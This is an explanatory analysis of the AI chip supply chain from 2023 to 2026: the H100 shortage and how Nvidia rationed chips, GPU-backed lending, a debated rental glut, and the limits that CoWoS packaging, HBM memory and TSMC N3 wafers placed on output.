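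Even rich customers had to wait for Nvidia's hardware. Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would take it as fast as Nvidia could deliver it, according to Climateer Investing's *Need Some H100 GPUs?* (2023). Fierce Electronics' *'Huge' GPU supply shortage due to AI needs, analyst Dylan Patel says* (2023) reported that Patel saw a "huge supply shortage" of networking equipment as well as GPUs. According to a February 2024 headline reposted by Climateer Investing (2024), even Nvidia was short of H100s for its supercomputer, Eos.

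Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's server business, disputed that there was a GPU shortage. He told VentureBeat that Nvidia was building plenty of GPUs and that cloud companies had sold much of their capacity in advance. A startup without a reservation still could not rent the chips.

Nvidia did not publish its deliveries to each customer. Pascal collected guesses about what each company held or had booked by mid-2023, and the market research firm Omdia estimated shipments for all of 2023.

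| Buyer | H100s held or booked by mid-2023 (Pascal) | H100s shipped in 2023 (Omdia) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10,000 to 40,000 | 150,000 |
| Meta | no figure | 150,000 |
| Google | about 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Amazon | no figure | 50,000 |
| Oracle | 10,000 to 40,000 | 50,000 |
| CoreWeave | 35,000 to 40,000 | 40,000 |

Omdia's estimates for Meta are reasonably close to the company's own figure. Omdia estimated 150,000 chips for 2023 and 224,000 for 2024, a total of 374,000, counting all chips of the H100's generation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would own 340,000 H100s by the end of 2024, according to Business Insider.

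Pascal also guessed at demand: 50,000 H100s for OpenAI, 22,000 for Inflection, 100,000 for Meta, 30,000 for each of four large clouds, 100,000 for the smaller clouds together and 10,000 for each of four other AI companies. The total is 432,000, worth about $15 billion. As he acknowledged, this counts some chips twice, because most of the AI companies would rent theirs from the clouds. Without OpenAI, Inflection and the four other AI companies, the total is 320,000, and with his lower figure for Meta, 25,000, it is 245,000.

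These numbers look too small to explain a shortage, since AIwire (2023) estimated in August that there would be 550,000 H100s for the year. They are low partly because Pascal left out Chinese companies, banks and most other businesses. Timing also contributed to the shortage, because customers wanted chips in July that Nvidia could not deliver until autumn or winter. Nvidia earned 69 per cent of that financial year's data-centre revenue in the second half, from August to January.

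### What startups and universities did without

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a lack of GPUs had delayed longer inputs for its models, image handling and a service for adapting models to customers' own data, according to Pascal. He told the US Senate that OpenAI would be glad if people used ChatGPT less. An anonymous source said that Microsoft's own staff had to queue for GPUs, probably because OpenAI was using so many.

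OpenAI had access to Microsoft's supply, but *GPU Shortage Intensifies* reported that startups had few options if they needed thousands of H100s to train a large model or serve a sudden rush of users. They could rent from a smaller cloud, sign a long contract or use older chips.

Universities were already short of data-centre GPUs before ChatGPT, and the H100 shortage made this worse. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that Stanford University's natural language processing group, one of the best known in the field, had 68 GPUs in total. Most university groups could not have afforded a server of eight H100s, which cost $300,000 to $380,000, even if one had been in stock. They studied smaller models or adapted models that companies had released, and few could test how a large model behaves at different stages of its training.

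### Why Nvidia did not simply charge more

AIwire reported that a new H100 card cost about $30,000 in August 2023, nine times the $3,320 that the Barron's writer Tae Kim estimated it cost to make, excluding the cost of designing the chip and its software. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 63 to 76 per cent in the year to January 2024. The increase overstates any rise in prices, because write-offs had lowered the first figure and cheaper components raised the second.

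Some buyers would still have paid more. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* reported eBay prices of $40,000 to $51,000 for second-hand H100s, 21 to 55 per cent above an original price of about $33,000. Most large buyers wanted complete servers, so the premium on single cards is only a rough guide to what they would have paid. If Nvidia could have charged 20 per cent more without selling fewer chips, it would have earned another $3.7 billion in the quarter ending in January 2024.

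Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the company's February earnings call that it did its best to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. Cloud companies knew Nvidia's product plans and how many chips they would get, so they could prepare. Avoiding customers who are not ready is sensible when chips are scarce, because it keeps H100s from sitting unused in warehouses, but it doesn't establish how to choose between two customers who are both ready.

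Protecting future sales is the most convincing reason for Nvidia's restraint. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, notes that customers who thought Nvidia had favourites might order more than they needed or turn to AMD. Over-ordering had already caused Nvidia problems in the glut of 2022. AMD launched a serious rival to the H100, the MI300X, in December 2023, and customers who felt exploited had more reason to pay for the software work needed to switch.

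Nvidia also benefited from having many customers. If it had sold to the highest bidders, a few hyperscalers might have bought nearly everything, and they would later have had more power to push prices down. Huang told analysts that Nvidia could sometimes supply a cloud company with chips and also bring it a customer for them. His account supports Pascal's earlier claim that a cloud company could get chips beyond its usual quota if they were for a startup Nvidia liked. Pascal wrote that Nvidia preferred well-known companies and startups with strong reputations, though a customer could also get a larger share by paying more upfront and committing to a bigger order.

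A more contentious explanation is that Nvidia favoured neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, over hyperscalers that design competing chips. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave in 2023, and CoreWeave was the first cloud to offer H100s. According to Omdia, CoreWeave received 40,000 H100s that year and Amazon 50,000, although Amazon's cloud revenue was about 400 times CoreWeave's. Pascal heard that Google was struggling to get H100s and that Oracle, which had no competing chip, had a good relationship with Nvidia. He labelled the idea of a deliberate preference as speculation.

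The same numbers have a more innocent explanation. Google and Amazon could run some of their work on their own accelerators, so they may have ordered fewer H100s. Both had also been slow to adopt InfiniBand, the fast networking that many H100 customers wanted. Microsoft was also developing its own accelerator, yet it received as many H100s as anyone. Nvidia clearly helped CoreWeave grow, but the evidence that Nvidia punished companies for designing rival chips is weak.

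French competition officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in November the company disclosed that regulators in the European Union and China had asked how it allocated supply. In June 2024 the French authority warned that accelerator suppliers might fix prices, restrict supply or treat customers unequally. This scrutiny gave Huang a reason to stress fairness in public. It is a weaker explanation for the rationing, because choosing between customers invites more questions about discrimination than charging everyone a higher price, and in the United States a high price alone is not illegal even for a monopolist.

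### Reservations, loans and shared clusters

Buyers responded by reserving GPUs for years at a time. Pascal found that startups building new models signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. Some companies ordered chips before they had any use for them because they feared that none would be left. A cloud executive said that scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies hoarded them, which made them scarcer.

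Long reservations suited the smaller clouds because the companies could borrow against them. In the first large loan of its kind, CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in August 2023 from lenders led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, using its H100s as security. Lambda, another neocloud, arranged a loan of up to $500 million in April 2024, and CoreWeave borrowed another $7.5 billion that May.

A hypothetical cloud company needs $100 million of GPUs and borrows $75 million at 12 per cent over four years, so it owes about $25 million a year. If a customer has agreed to pay $45 million a year and running the machines costs $8 million, the company has $37 million a year to cover the debt. If the customer goes bankrupt and the GPUs then rent for half as much, only $14.5 million is left. The company can't pay, and the lender has to recover its money from used chips that lose value every year. Lenders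 therefore look closely at the customer as well as the hardware. Microsoft, a very safe customer, provided 35 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62 per cent in 2024.

These loans let small companies with little cash compete with hyperscalers for H100s. They did not increase the number of H100s, so they probably made the queue longer.

Sharing schemes could get more use out of the existing supply of GPUs. In late 2023 Amazon introduced Capacity Blocks, which let customers book a group of GPUs for a short period, initially up to 14 days. Amazon said this meant customers didn't have to hold on to idle GPUs. A startup that trained a model for two weeks every few months could leave the chips to others in between.

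Investors also bought or rented clusters for the startups they backed. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up a cluster of 2,512 H100s in June 2023, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz planned to expand a similar programme to more than 20,000 GPUs.

Governments started public programmes for researchers, but these were small or slow. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a national AI research resource in January 2024, with computing time donated by companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. Britain ordered a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, less than 2 per cent of the number that Zuckerberg expected Meta to own. The full machine opened in July 2025, long after the worst of the H100 shortage. In March 2024, India approved a plan to provide at least 10,000 GPUs.

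### How the shortage eased

Nvidia increased its supply quickly, helped by TSMC's growing packaging capacity. Its data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $22.6 billion a year later, according to Nvidia (2024). By February 2024 UBS estimated that the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months. Nvidia gave this estimate some support when it said its purchase commitments had dipped to $16.1 billion because some components were arriving sooner.

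The US tightened its export rules in October 2023, which also freed chips for other customers. China had usually provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but its share dropped to around 5 per cent in the following quarter. Nvidia's main accelerator for China, the H800, was an H100 with slower links, so it used the same wafers, memory and packaging.

Demand from some startups fell at the same time. Inflection had been among the most ambitious buyers, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its technology, a deal that Microsoft's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) records. Other startups found they could adapt free models such as Meta's Llama 3 instead of training their own, and many tried to rent out the reserved GPUs they no longer needed.

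### The claim that there were too many GPUs

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024) that the shortage had mostly ended, but he doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the chips. He estimated that Nvidia's data-centre sales would reach $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled that figure because GPUs make up about half the cost of a data centre, and doubled it again to leave the companies using the GPUs a 50 per cent margin. AI services would then have to bring in $600 billion a year, far more than they earned at the time. The result depends heavily on the second doubling, since a company could accept a lower margin for some years, and on how long the chips last.

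In October 2024 Eugene Cheah, who ran an AI cloud company, argued in *$2 H100s: How the GPU Bubble Burst* that the rental market had too many H100s. The price of renting one had fallen from about $8 an hour to around $2. He blamed companies reselling capacity they had reserved, the many new cloud providers that had opened during the shortage, and a drop in the number of startups training models from scratch.

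Falling rents show that H100s had become easier to get, but not necessarily that there was a glut. The $8 price came from a period of panic. In March 2024, Nvidia also announced Blackwell, a faster generation, which reduced what customers would pay to reserve an H100 for three years.

Nvidia's inventory is a better test of whether it was overproducing. The last row shows inventory divided by the cost of what Nvidia sold in the quarter, converted into days.

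| | January 2023 | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | $5.16 billion | $5.28 billion | $10.08 billion |
| Cost of goods sold in the quarter | $2.22 billion | $5.31 billion | $10.61 billion |
| Days of stock | 212 | 90 | 86 |

Nvidia's inventory nearly doubled in 2024, but its sales grew just as fast. By contrast, its inventory in January 2023 reflected a glut, after demand for gaming cards had collapsed.

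This test would miss GPUs that customers had bought and left idle. Evidence about their use is less complete, but most of it supports the same conclusion. Growth at Amazon's cloud business rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 19 per cent in 2024, and Microsoft said throughout the year that it had more demand for AI than it could serve, though both companies had an interest in defending their spending. But Cheah's argument was about rented H100s, and it was largely right about those. Small clouds had more GPUs than they could rent out at the prices they had counted on, while the largest companies wanted more.

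### The Blackwell delay

Huang said in May 2024 that Blackwell would bring in a lot of revenue that year. In August The Information, a technology news site, reported that a design flaw had delayed Blackwell by at least three months. Nvidia confirmed later that month that it had changed the mask, the template for printing the chip's circuits, to get more working chips from each wafer. Huang said in October that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault and had reduced the yield.

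The Blackwell delay makes Nvidia's sales in late 2024 harder to interpret. Some customers who would have waited for Blackwell probably bought H100s or H200s instead, so strong sales of the older chips do not prove that demand for them would have lasted. But the delay could not have kept total sales growing if customers already had more GPUs than they wanted, because they could have bought nothing until Blackwell arrived.

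Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose every quarter and reached $35.6 billion in the three months to January 2025. Blackwell chips accounted for about $11 billion of that in their first quarter of large-scale sales. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 76 to 73 per cent over the year, and the company expected it to fall to about 71 per cent in the next quarter.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained with comparatively little computing power. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. A month later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called demand for its Blackwell chips "extraordinary" (McKenna, 2025, *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*). Huang had an interest in saying so, but his customers' budgets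 were consistent with his claim. Amazon planned to spend at least about $100 billion in 2025, most of it on AI (Fortune, 2025).

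## Packaging and memory as the limits on output in 2025

According to most accounts, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited accelerator output in 2025 more than processor wafers did. The main numerical evidence is Epoch AI's estimates of the share of each input used for AI. A large share does not prove a shortage, so the case also depends on what suppliers and buyers said and did.

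### How CoWoS joins a processor to its memory

CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, starts with a silicon wafer that does no computing. TSMC builds layers of copper wiring on it, along with vertical connections that carry signals and power to the underside (Hu, Liang and colleagues, *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*). The wafer holds many copies of this wiring, and each copy is an interposer, the base layer of one package.

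Machines then set tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer. The chips rest on solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart, so the machines must place them to within a micrometre (Nenni, 2026, *The Chronicle of TSMC CoWoS*). After that, the packager cuts the wafer into separate modules and attaches each one to a substrate. Large packages can warp during this work because their materials expand by different amounts when heated.

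Designers wanted larger interposers so that each package could hold more processors and memory. A lithography machine can print at most about 830 square millimetres at once, an area known as one reticle. To make anything larger, TSMC prints neighbouring areas separately and lines up their wiring. It had made interposers of up to about 2,500 square millimetres this way, but Hu and colleagues, engineers at TSMC, expected that making much larger ones would slow production and lower the yield.

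CoWoS-L replaces the single large silicon interposer of the older version, CoWoS-S, with small silicon bridges set in a moulded base. The bridges provide dense wiring only where two chips need it. In 2024, TSMC began volume production of CoWoS-L packages with an interposer of 3.5 reticles, according to TSMC's *CoWoS®*. Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

TSMC assembles the packages on round wafers, so larger interposers mean fewer packages from each wafer. The counts below assume that the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable.

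| Size of interposer | Area | Number that fit on a 12-inch wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reticle (25.5 × 32.5 mm) | 830 mm² | 64 |
| 3 reticles (43 × 58 mm) | 2,490 mm² | 20 |
| 3.5 reticles (50 × 58 mm) | 2,900 mm² | 16 |

A line that handles 10,000 wafers a month could therefore assemble 200,000 packages of the middle size but only 160,000 of the largest. When packages get bigger, the number of accelerators grows more slowly than wafer capacity.

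### How fast capacity grew

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects these estimates from industry analysts.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000 to 110,000 |

TSMC repeatedly raised its plans for CoWoS capacity. In 2023 it reportedly intended to go from 8,000 wafers a month to about 20,000 by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*, but it reached nearly twice that. In 2024 it announced growth of over 60 per cent a year until at least 2026, as AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026* reports. At 60 per cent a year, capacity would roughly quadruple in three years, while the midpoints in the table imply a nearly sevenfold increase.

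Packaging lines could grow this quickly because the main wait was for equipment. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) describes orders that TSMC placed with toolmakers in March for delivery in the fourth quarter, which is much less time than a new wafer fab takes. But by October 2024 the toolmakers had almost no delivery slots left for 2025, according to a trade report reposted by TechPowerUp. The same report's forecast that TSMC would reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2025 was too optimistic.

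### How Epoch AI estimated AI's share

Epoch AI first estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers. It measured HBM by value and counted wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes as advanced.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing the revenue from each chip model by its average price. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI has to estimate how much came from each model. It then uses each model's size, memory and yields to work out how many wafers and how much HBM were used.

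Sales figures omit chips that a company has made but not sold, so Epoch AI counts Nvidia's inventory too. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of it to GPUs. Dividing the value of those GPUs by the cost of making one gives an approximate number of units. Some half-finished units had used only a logic wafer, while others had also used memory and packaging. Epoch AI also adds the H20s that Nvidia could not export. It does not adjust for the stocks that Google's and Amazon's partners hold, so it probably underestimates how much of these inputs the two companies used.

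Because chips ship weeks after their parts are made, the first estimate compared 2025's chips with supply from a slightly earlier period. The three supply totals were:

- **Packaging:** 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers. Epoch AI drew straight lines between the year-end capacity estimates and added up the months.
- **Memory:** $31.6 billion of HBM. This rests on statements by Micron that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
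- **Logic:** 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC had 90 per cent of the market, the world total was about 445,000.

Outsiders do not know many of these prices and yields exactly, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and a most likely value. It then picks a random value from each range, calculates the shares and repeats this 10,000 times, according to its *FAQ*. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 per cent of results give its margin of error. The method treats the uncertain numbers as independent, so the true margin is wider if several of them are wrong in the same direction, perhaps because they come from the same analysts.

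A later version of the model gives somewhat lower shares.

| Input | Four companies, first estimate for 2025 | Four companies, revised | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| HBM, by value | over 90% | 90% | 46% | 69% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 12% | 10% | 5% | 7% |

The new version gives a lower packaging share partly because it compares demand with a larger supply, about 645,000 wafers for the calendar year. The general picture is the same in both versions.

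Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan calculated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. Some other comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. For example, Epoch AI checks its packaging shares against the trade site SemiWiki, which also supplied many of Epoch AI's capacity figures.

TSMC's accounts are a better check. Packaging brought in slightly over 10 per cent of its 2025 revenue, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), or a little over $12 billion. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that CoWoS accounts for 70 to 85 per cent of packaging revenue, which would be roughly $9 billion to $10 billion. In Epoch AI's model, the four companies spent $8.3 billion on 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity, so all of it would have cost about $9.5 billion.

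### What 100,000 B200s require

Nvidia's B200, one of the first Blackwell chips, shows why the shares differ so much. It has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each and 192 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI puts the most likely die yield at 60 per cent, the price of HBM at $15 per gigabyte and the packaging yield between 65 and 95 per cent. This example uses a packaging yield of 80 per cent.

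To get 100,000 working B200s, the packager has to start 125,000, which require 250,000 good dies. A wafer holds about 65 dies of this size, and 39 of them work, so the order takes about 6,400 logic wafers. At 16 packages per wafer, it also takes about 7,800 CoWoS wafers. The memory costs $2,880 per package, or $360 million for all 125,000.

The last column shows how many B200s the world's entire supply of each input would have been enough to make.

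| Input | Needed for 100,000 B200s | Supply for 2025's chips | B200s this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 6,400 | about 3.35 million | 52 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 7,800 | about 600,000 | 7.7 million |
| HBM | $360 million | $31.6 billion | 8.8 million |

A B200 uses almost as much of an advanced logic wafer as it does of a CoWoS packaging wafer. AI's share of advanced logic wafers is small because foundries make more than five times as many of them as CoWoS wafers, and most of the logic wafers go into phones and computers.

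The packaging and memory limits are too close in this example to say which would be reached first. If 19 packages fitted on a wafer instead of 16, memory would be the tighter limit. Memory is clearly the tighter limit for the B300, which Nvidia sold in large numbers later in 2025. Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so at the same price per gigabyte the HBM supply would allow only 5.9 million chips. The package is about the same size, so packaging would still allow 7.7 million.

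The cost of packaging and memory does not explain why they limited output. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM in a B200 at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and the two logic dies at $900. Failed packages add about $1,000.

### Whether a high share means a shortage

AI companies would have bought a very high share of HBM and CoWoS output even in a glut, because both have few uses outside AI. C.C. Wei of TSMC said of CoWoS in January 2025 that "today is all AI-focused" (*TSM Q4 2024 Earnings Call*).

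Epoch AI measures HBM supply by what the memory makers sold, so its figures would not include an idle production line. For packaging, it uses estimates of capacity, which should include idle machines. A share near 100 per cent is therefore better evidence of full production lines for packaging than for memory, although it depends on rough estimates of capacity at the end of each year.

Supply could be tight even if accelerators used only a small share of capacity, because other customers might want the rest. In July 2025 Wei said that TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity was very tight and its 3-nanometre capacity even tighter.

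The worked example suggests why logic was still the easier limit to overcome. A million extra B200s would have needed about 64,000 logic wafers, or 2 per cent of the supply. Accelerator designers could have got those by outbidding a few phone or computer companies. The same chips would have needed 13 per cent of all CoWoS wafers and 11 per cent of all HBM, and AI companies were already using nearly all of both.

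**Packaging.** In his January 2025 remark, Wei went on to admit that TSMC "cannot even meet customers' need". Investors had heard reports that customers were cutting their CoWoS orders, but TSMC dismissed these as rumours, according to TMTPOST's *TSMC Denies CoWoS Order Cuts, Confirms Continued Expansion* (2025). In July, Wei said TSMC was still trying to "narrow the gap" between CoWoS supply and demand. In October, he described capacity for both wafers and packaging as very tight, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025).

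A supplier benefits when customers believe capacity is scarce, so TSMC's spending is better evidence of a shortage than its statements. Packaging used to take about 10 per cent or less of its investment. By January 2026 TSMC put packaging, mask-making and some smaller items at 10 to 20 per cent of a much larger budget.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures partly contradict Wei's account. They show the four companies using 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83 to 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. The remaining capacity may have gone to other buyers or sat unused, or the model may be wrong. Epoch AI also cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S packages built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. If so, both accounts could be right, because spare capacity for CoWoS-S, the older type, did not help Nvidia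 make more Blackwell chips.

The evidence for a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stronger, especially in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI found that all three makers had effectively sold out. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest maker, and for the lithography machines. They would have little reason to do that if they could order more memory.

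The four companies' share of HBM also rose, from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. US export controls explain only part of the increase. Chinese companies had rushed to stock up before the rules took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung may have sent them 7 million stacks that month alone. Purchases by buyers outside the four fell from about $6 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, but if they had stayed at $6 billion, the four companies would still have taken 83 per cent of the 2025 supply.

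HBM's share of the cost of making accelerators rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Each chip also carried more HBM over that period, so the increase doesn't show that HBM became more expensive.

### Three memory makers and Nvidia's tests

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell much of their HBM about a year ahead. Micron said in March 2024 that it had sold its entire 2024 supply and allocated most of its 2025 supply. In December 2025 it said it had agreed on prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM. Because prices are fixed in advance, a sudden rise in demand first leaves orders unfilled, and contract prices may not change until the next negotiations.

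Memory makers also used these contracts to decide how much factory space to move to HBM, which left less for ordinary memory. The contracts did little to help a customer that discovered midyear that it needed more HBM.

A memory maker can't sell HBM to Nvidia until the stacks pass Nvidia's tests, a process called qualification. Engineers check whether the memory runs at the right speed beside the processor without using too much power or getting too hot. Each new generation and each taller version of the stack has to pass. The testing makes financial sense because a B200 has eight stacks worth about $360 each, and one bad stack can ruin the whole package, which contains $3,800 of memory and logic.

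Samsung struggled with these tests. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Samsung's latest HBM had failed because of heat and power use, though Samsung said testing was going smoothly. That October, Samsung acknowledged a delay in selling HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, to a major customer. Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E reportedly passed Nvidia's tests only in September 2025, about a year and a half after Samsung announced it. By then Samsung had fallen to third place in the HBM market, with 17 per cent of sales in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research.

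The delay made the shortage worse for Nvidia than for some of its rivals. AMD was already using Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E in its MI350 accelerators. Most of the stacks Samsung sent to China in December 2024 were probably HBM2e, an older generation that Nvidia could not have used in a B200. Total HBM sales therefore overstate how much memory was available for Nvidia's newest chips.

### Other packagers and Intel's EMIB

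Other companies can do part of TSMC's packaging work. The two main candidates are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, which specialise in packaging and testing chips. AnandTech's *TSMC* quotes a TSMC manager who wanted such companies to expand and said that TSMC does the CoWoS work while its partners handle the substrate. Outsourcing the substrate work can free space and staff at TSMC, but it doesn't produce more interposers.

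ASE and Amkor also have some capacity for similar packages. In August 2024 DIGITIMES forecast that the two together would reach 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC. That would be about a fifth of the three companies' total. Epoch AI's supply figure covers only TSMC, so its packaging share would be too high if ASE and Amkor packaged a significant number of the chips it counts.

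Intel's alternative is the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), which places small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the edges of neighbouring chips. CoWoS-L uses similar bridges, but EMIB needs no interposer beneath the whole package. Intel can cut many bridges from one wafer, so larger packages use less wafer capacity than they would with an interposer. However, the substrate is harder to make, because its manufacturer has to embed the bridges precisely and keep a large package flat. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to improve the power supply.

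EMIB did little to relieve the shortage in 2025. Epoch AI describes CoWoS as the packaging for virtually all high-end AI accelerators. A designer who switches from CoWoS to EMIB has to rework the connections between the chips and retest the whole package. By July 2026 analysts were asking TSMC whether EMIB-T threatened its wafer business, according to StatementDog, but TSMC still welcomed rival packaging capacity.

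## Wafers, memory and the squeeze on phones in 2026

In 2025, a designer who needed more logic wafers for AI accelerators could still get them by outbidding a few phone or computer companies. That became much harder in 2026, when most new accelerators moved to N3, the TSMC node that phone and PC processors already filled. AI servers also used a growing share of the world's DRAM. Memory prices rose sharply, and in the third quarter phone shipments fell by more than a fifth.

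### Why so many accelerators came to N3 at once

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, at first mostly for phones and PCs. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for what it offered. More customers came for a later version, N3E, which needs far fewer passes through the most expensive lithography machines. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip supply chain, names Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel as the main customers of those years. It describes all the main families of accelerators moving to N3 in 2026.

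| Company | Accelerator | TSMC node |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin, the successor to Blackwell | N3 (Blackwell uses the N5 family) |
| Google | TPU v7 and v8 | N3 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3 |
| AMD | MI350 | N3 |
| AMD | MI400 | N2 for the computing dies, N3 for the supporting ones |
| Meta | MTIA, in much smaller numbers | N3 |

Accelerators had reached N7 and N5 about two years after phones did, and they reached N3 after a similar delay, but this time phone makers were still using the node heavily. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) notes that high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to N2 in large numbers by April. Neither phone makers nor accelerator designers could switch manufacturers at short notice, because most chip designs are settled one to three years ahead and Samsung and Intel were behind TSMC in 3-nanometre production.

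Accelerators also create demand for other N3 chips. Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor that works alongside Rubin, uses N3, as do the switches that link the GPUs and some of the chips that drive the optical cables. TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts in July that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had revived demand for general-purpose processors in AI data centres. He said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was working with customers to balance how many wafers went to each kind of chip.

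### What 60 per cent of N3 means

Chiam and colleagues projected in March that AI would use just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They counted server processors and networking chips as AI and calculated its share of N3 wafers alone. Epoch AI's 12 per cent for 2025 covered only four companies' AI chips, as a share of all wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes.

Phones were expected to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If phones used all of the roughly 40 per cent of N3 output that AI did not, total output would be about 1.1 million wafers, of which AI would use about 650,000. Both totals must be higher in reality, because PC processors also use some of that 40 per cent. But 650,000 wafers would be only about a fifth of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI counted for 2025.

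So the two estimates are compatible, and AI's use of wafers grew a lot between them. The 650,000 doesn't include Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues still expected to ship in larger numbers than Rubin that year.

The 86 per cent figure for 2027 needs more caution because it depends partly on phone makers moving to N2, which many had planned anyway. A phone maker that leaves N3 for a better node hasn't lost out to AI in the same way as one that can't get the wafers it ordered. Chiam and colleagues think that the shortage sped up the move and that companies staying on N3 probably won't get all the wafers they want.

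### Why TSMC could not add wafers quickly

Because fabs take so long to build and fill, the wafers made in 2026 came mostly from investments that TSMC made by about 2024. TSMC spent about $36 billion in 2022. Its annual spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, although the AI build-out began in late 2022, according to Chiam and colleagues. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records that in October 2025 the company expected to spend $40 billion to $42 billion that year.

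TSMC then raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion by July. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News, so it would need to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of that range. Wei gave higher tool prices as one reason for the increase, so some of the extra money does not add capacity.

TSMC could not solve the problem within the year by spending more, because it was short of cleanrooms, the filtered halls where chipmaking tools stand. It could order more tools but had nowhere to put them until new cleanrooms were ready. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage of cleanrooms to last about two years, during which a customer could get more N3 wafers only if another gave some up. TSMC was adding three more N3 fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In July it promised another $100 billion for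 Arizona, but Wei gave no schedule for spending it.

In the meantime, TSMC increased output from its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC would send some steps to other fabs. TSMC was still converting N5 tools.

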